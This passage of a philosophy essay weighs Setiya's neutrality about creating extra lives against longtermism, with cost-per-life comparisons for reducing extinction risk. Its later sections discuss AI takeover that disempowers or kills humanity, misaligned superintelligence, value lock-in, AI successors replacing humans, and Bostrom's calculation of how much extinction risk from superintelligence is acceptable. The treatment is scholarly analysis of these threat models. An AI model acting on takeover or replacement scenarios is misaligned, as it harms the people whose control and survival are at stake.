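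City Journal notes that MacAskill considers the possibility that an AI we create could replace us after human extinction. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes the future he hopes for as cosmic expansion by hyperintelligent beings only remotely descended from humans. On the total view, such beings could make up for our disappearance if they had enough well-being. Setiya probably thinks they couldn't, since their happiness would give us no reason to create them and he wants a human story to continue. AI successors might go on reducing ignorance, but they couldn't do justice to people who had all died.

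AI systems could still matter morally without sharing our common humanity. Dogs don't share it either, and it is still wrong to torture them. The remark may be more about whether AI can judge moral questions. If morality rests on something AI can't share, a system might reason brilliantly and still never arrive at it. Someone who thinks moral facts exist independently of us could be more hopeful that AI would discover them.

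It can also be unclear what counts as human extinction. In one online debate about extinction, *Discussion Thread*, a participant asks whether leaving the world to an AI system would still count as extinction if some small part of the system had moral value. A longtermist can skip that question and ask how much value there is, but Setiya needs to know whether the human story is still going. For descendants who change gradually over a million years, there may be no clear answer.

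### Longtermism without extra lives

Much of longtermism doesn't depend on the value of extra lives. Steele distinguishes the claim that extra lives can make up for losses to present people from the claim that large enough gains to people far in the future can do so. The second claim compares populations of the same size, so neutrality has no bearing on it. Setiya accepts that future people matter, so it is hard for him to reject this second claim.

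Neutrality stops tiny changes in extinction risk from outweighing everything else, but it doesn't stop tiny chances of improving the whole future from doing so. Suppose 8 trillion people are going to exist, and you have a one-in-a-million chance of making each of their lives better by an eighth of the value of a good life. The expected gain is worth a million good lives, as much as saving a million people today.

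The most plausible way to affect so many lives is to prevent the lock-in of bad values, for instance by a regime that can't be removed. Setiya lists value lock-in, along with pandemics and nuclear war, among the risks we may be doing too little about. For someone who accepts neutrality, lock-in could well be a greater concern than extinction, because its victims would actually exist.

One could respond by giving tiny probabilities less weight than expected value does. But in *Puzzles for Everyone*, Chappell points to a difficulty with this response. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that any theory of uncertain prospects must either let tiny chances of enormous gains dominate, permit us to pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or give up transitivity.

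A better response is to doubt that we can influence the far future to this degree. Steele recommends challenging longtermists on such empirical questions. Wilkinson reaches a similar view in *How to neglect the long term*, arguing that rejecting longtermism regardless of the facts has severe theoretical drawbacks. Bramble says most longtermists already admit that we are poor at predicting very long-term effects, and that they therefore recommend fairly conventional policies for now. Doubt about our influence is a good reply to most schemes for improving life a million years from now, but it is weaker against lock-in, because a regime designed to last might succeed.

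### Uncertainty about neutrality

Someone who finds neutrality convincing may still think the total view could be right, and on one approach to moral uncertainty, even a small credence in that view can give extinction risk substantial weight. You multiply the value each theory assigns to an option by your credence in the theory, then add the results. On the total view, Setiya's cut in extinction risk is worth 8 million lives. If you have 12.5 percent credence in that view and the extra lives count for nothing on neutrality, the cut is worth a million lives, the same as the alternative. With a future population of a trillion trillion, a credence of one in a trillion would be enough to make the two options equal.

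Philosophers dispute this method because it needs a common scale for the two theories. The calculation assumes that saving a life today is worth the same amount on both, and that the total view just adds value for future people. Neither theory implies that they should be compared that way. We could instead scale them so that this choice matters equally on each, and then the total view would decide the matter only if you were more than 50 percent confident in it. The method also gives the most influence to the theory on which the most is at stake, however unlikely that theory is.

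Another problem with the calculation is that it assigns extra lives a value of zero under neutrality, as if adding them were exactly as good as not adding them. MacAskill's migraine argument refutes that reading of neutrality, and Setiya rejects it. If adding the lives is only on a par with not adding them, there is no single number to multiply by your credence in neutrality.

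## The case for reducing extinction risk for the sake of people alive now

Extinction would kill everyone now alive, which would be terrible whether or not extra lives have value. Someone can therefore accept Setiya's neutrality about creating them and still think that reducing extinction risk is a priority, as long as the risk over the next few decades is large and we can reduce it.

The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), a few months before Setiya's review appeared, and the journalist Matthew Yglesias made it in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, address it to longtermists who want to influence governments. None of them were replying to Setiya. Chappell did reply to him by name, but he attacked neutrality. The argument from present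 lives grants neutrality, so Setiya needs a different answer to it.

### Setiya's example with only the living counted

In Setiya's example, if only the 8 billion people now alive count, the one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so you should save the million people today instead. To match a million lives, the cut would have to be one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points, which is a thousand times the cut needed if 8 trillion future people count. But a cut of a full percentage point would save 80 million living people in expectation, so reducing extinction risk would then be much better than saving the million.

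In one way this calculation is more robust than the longtermist one, which assumes that humanity will have a very long future. If you count only people alive now, you need to assume only that they will be safe enough afterwards to live out their lives.

How reducing extinction risk compares with other causes then depends on what the reduction costs. According to Greaves and MacAskill's paper, the best charities working on present-day problems save a life for about $4,000. Alexander's figure for charities like those recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities by their cost-effectiveness, works out at about $4,300. At $4,000 a life, saving a million people costs $4 billion. To match that, a programme to prevent extinction would have to reduce the risk by 0.0125 percentage points for $4 billion, or by a full percentage point for $320 billion.

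The two programmes that Greaves and MacAskill discuss fall far short of this. If only people alive now count, asteroid detection costs about $45 billion per expected life saved, and strengthening health systems against pandemics costs about $69 million. Both would also save lives by preventing smaller disasters, but on these figures a donor has little reason to prefer them to malaria nets.

### What a government should pay

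Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic about how much money can reduce the risk. They consider a decade of American spending on better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, AI safety research and several other measures. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

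US agencies already put a price on small risks of death, using what citizens will pay to avoid them. The lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range is about $7 million per life saved. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
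3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting it by 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

The benefits exceed the cost even if we give no weight to foreigners or future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. Using that estimate, along with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

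Much depends on Shulman and Thornley's claim that spending $400 billion would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which they don't fully defend. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and suggest that the spending would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They have firmer support for the pandemic measures, which can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Economists have estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. If the measures lowered the annual chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, they would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost.

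Spending to reduce extinction risk is much easier to justify for a government that will pay $7 million to save a citizen than for a donor who can save a child for $4,000. Cutting the chance of 5 billion deaths worldwide by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people in expectation. The table compares the cost per life saved, without discounting.

| Spending | Cost | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
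|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | $1.2 billion | 0.03 | $45 billion |
| Pandemic preparedness | $250 billion | 3,600 | $69 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.1-point cut | $400 billion | 5 million | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.5-point cut | $400 billion | 25 million | $16,000 |
| Best charities for present-day problems | any | – | $4,000 |

The estimates differ partly because the first two rows count only deaths from extinction, while Shulman and Thornley count any catastrophe that kills 5 billion people, which is more likely. The rest of the gap probably comes from different guesses about how much the money would achieve. Even on Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate, the whole package costs four times as much per life saved as the best charities. So the argument gives governments a strong reason to spend more, but it doesn't show that a donor should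 switch from malaria charities to reducing extinction risk.

Some parts of the package may be much more cost-effective than the average. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The best charities could save 2.5 million people with that money, so the AI spending would save as many in expectation if it cut the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.05 percentage points.

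### How large is the risk from AI?

Shulman and Thornley use estimates from 2020 to 2022. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10 percent over the next century, and Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put it above 10 percent before 2070. In a survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment.

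A more recent and much starker warning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they regard superintelligent AI as almost certain doom.

However, AI systems could take control of the world without causing extinction, leaving most people alive but powerless. Longtermists can often ignore this distinction, because humanity might lose most of its future either way. But if we are counting present lives, the difference could be 8 billion deaths. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that deploying a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would kill everyone.

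Shulman and Thornley don't make this distinction. They treat Ord's whole 10 percent for AI as a chance of at least 5 billion deaths, and combine it with his 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. That gives 17 percent over a century, or 1.85 percent over a decade. If AI takeovers never killed people on that scale, the total would be only about 0.8 percent over a decade. To cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the package would then have to remove an eighth of it instead of an eighteenth. On the other hand, a count of deaths leaves out the harm of permanent disempowerment, which could be awful for the living even if nobody died.

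With moderate assumptions, reducing AI risk can still compete with other causes. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover in the coming years is 10 percent, and one takeover in four would kill everyone. That makes 200 million expected deaths, so removing one two-hundredth of the risk would be worth as much as saving a million people. But someone with the same population ethics who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in 10,000 would have to save the million, since even eliminating the risk would save only 800,000 lives in expectation.

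### Does longtermism change what we should do?

Alexander thinks it rarely does. He cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. He argues that if such a system might kill you and everyone you know, you don't need to care about your descendants in the year 30,000 to want to prevent it.

Alexander has to invent a case where longtermism matters. In it, you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only present people should be indifferent, while a longtermist should choose to try to prevent the war. But Alexander says that people almost never have the first option.

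Alexander is similarly doubtful about one-in-a-million cuts in extinction risk. On his figures, such a cut is worth about 7,000 present lives, and charities could save that many for $30 million. He thinks anyone with $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more. If so, choices like the one in Setiya's example hardly ever arise. But in the table's pandemic estimate, $250 billion buys a cut of less than one in a million. Alexander's optimism may be justified for AI, where a little money might go further, but it isn't obviously right in general.

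Replying in the comments, MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more about catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he called the agreement between longtermists and others about what to do "a very fragile state of affairs." If progress in AI slowed, people who had joined the cause out of fear for their own lives might drift away. They might also neglect the danger that AI would do what its makers wanted and lock in bad values.

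Shulman and Thornley expect the two approaches to reduce existential risk by similar amounts, because the most effective measures are also good value for the living and further spending achieves less and less. They imagine that an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading widely this decade and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Halving either factor removes half a percentage point, but halving the other as well removes only another quarter of a point. A longtermist government would keep spending anyway, and Shulman and Thornley think it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for ever smaller reductions. They doubt that voters would accept this.

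The two approaches do disagree about how much it matters that some people survive. A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through a catastrophe would be poor value if only people alive now count, because it would save so few of them. On the total view, those survivors might save the whole future by rebuilding civilization. Setiya also has some reason to fund refuges, because they would let the human story continue. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend as much on them as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 each, that would come to $1.65 billion a year.

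They think people could come to want this, and cite a survey that poses a problem for Setiya. At first, only 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, which fits Parfit's guess about what most people think. The figure rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. If neutrality were true, the quality of future lives shouldn't make extinction any worse. So when Setiya sides with the majority about Parfit's comparison, he may be relying on a judgement that many people would give up after thinking about the future.

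Preventing nuclear war, by contrast, is a higher priority for those concerned with people alive now than for longtermists. Ord estimates a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by one. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect a longtermist government to move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics. Setiya would presumably oppose this move, since he found MacAskill too relaxed about a war that kills 99 percent of humanity.

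An extinction in 2150 would kill almost nobody alive today, so it hardly counts on the narrow person-affecting view. Setiya seems to hold a wider view, on which the deaths of people alive in 2150 count as much as ours. He can therefore care about distant risks, though we probably know less about how to reduce them.

### What living people could gain from AI

MacAskill also worried about appealing to self-interest because people who learn how much AI could do for them might decide that the benefits are worth the risk and try to speed up its development. Four years later, Bostrom worked out how much risk such people should accept.

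He assumes that people now alive have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97 percent.

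That compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research lowers the risk, though people go on dying in the meantime, about 170,000 a day. On his formula, if each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent, about eight months if it starts at 20 percent, and not at all if it starts at 5 percent. In more elaborate models, he often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, because researchers will learn most about safety once they have the system to study.

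Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts this as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* doesn't on its own support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

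Neutrality leaves Setiya more exposed to this argument than longtermists are. Longtermists can say that avoiding even a small risk to trillions of future people is worth a long delay, but he can't. Counting the value of continuing the human story helps him little. His view of the 99 percent war implies that the story is worth less than 7.84 billion lives, or roughly one more life for each person now alive. If we value that extra life at 40 years too, the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97 percent to about 94.5 percent.

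Setiya's objection to how Bostrom adds up years is stronger. As Bostrom observes, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. If 1,400 years would be only twice as good for you as 40, you should refuse any risk of death above 50 percent to get them. Bostrom allows for this by making extra years count for less as life gets longer, but he uses a mild adjustment from health economics, and his recommended delays remain fairly short. Someone who values a normal lifespan much more than the centuries after it would wait longer.

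It also matters who bears the risk. Bostrom says we could interpret *x* as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would then pass his first test, since the survivors would gain more years than everyone else lost. Setiya cares about how particular people fare and thinks altruism must respect their rights, so he would surely reject that trade. His objection is weaker if everyone faces the same risk and the same possible gain. But the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, and many people would refuse the gamble if asked.

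Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, use the possibility of much longer lives to defend longtermism itself. Even on a view that counts only existing people, the far future can matter, because some of them might live to see it if anti-ageing treatments work. Gustafsson and Kosonen assume that someone who stops ageing has a 0.13 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 770 years. If you would otherwise live another 50 years, an 8 percent chance of such a treatment is enough to give you more expected years of life after the next century than during it.

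They also defend the stronger claim that what happens after the next century matters overwhelmingly more to some living people than what happens before then. Stopping ageing wouldn't be enough, because accidents would still kill people. So they turn to uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as a computer simulation. They argue that a simulation could make many copies of itself, that a person could survive as all of them, and that the well-being of every copy could add to the value of that person's future. The argument requires several controversial assumptions about personal identity. One could also reasonably doubt that a million copies would be anything like a million times better for you than one.

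Extreme longevity would make extinction a greater loss to each of us, but it wouldn't necessarily raise the priority of extinction risk over malaria, because children saved by malaria nets could also live for centuries. If everyone has the same prospects, a cut in extinction risk must still be one in 8,000 to match saving a million people. Longevity matters more to the choice between caution and speed in developing AI. Gustafsson and Kosonen agree with Bostrom that it favours speed. They say their view supports taking greater existential risks than ordinary longtermism does, because fast progress makes life extension more likely to arrive in time.

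### Where Setiya and longtermists still disagree

Setiya allows that we may be doing far less than we should about pandemics, nuclear war and value lock-in, so he could support most of Shulman and Thornley's package without giving up anything in his review. He and a longtermist might vote for the same budget for now, but they would disagree about when to stop increasing it. If a charity can save a life for $4,000, concern for the living justifies paying up to $320 billion for each percentage-point reduction in extinction risk, or at most about twice that if the human story matters as much as Setiya's views allow. A longtermist who counts 8 trillion future people should be willing to pay $320 trillion for the same reduction.
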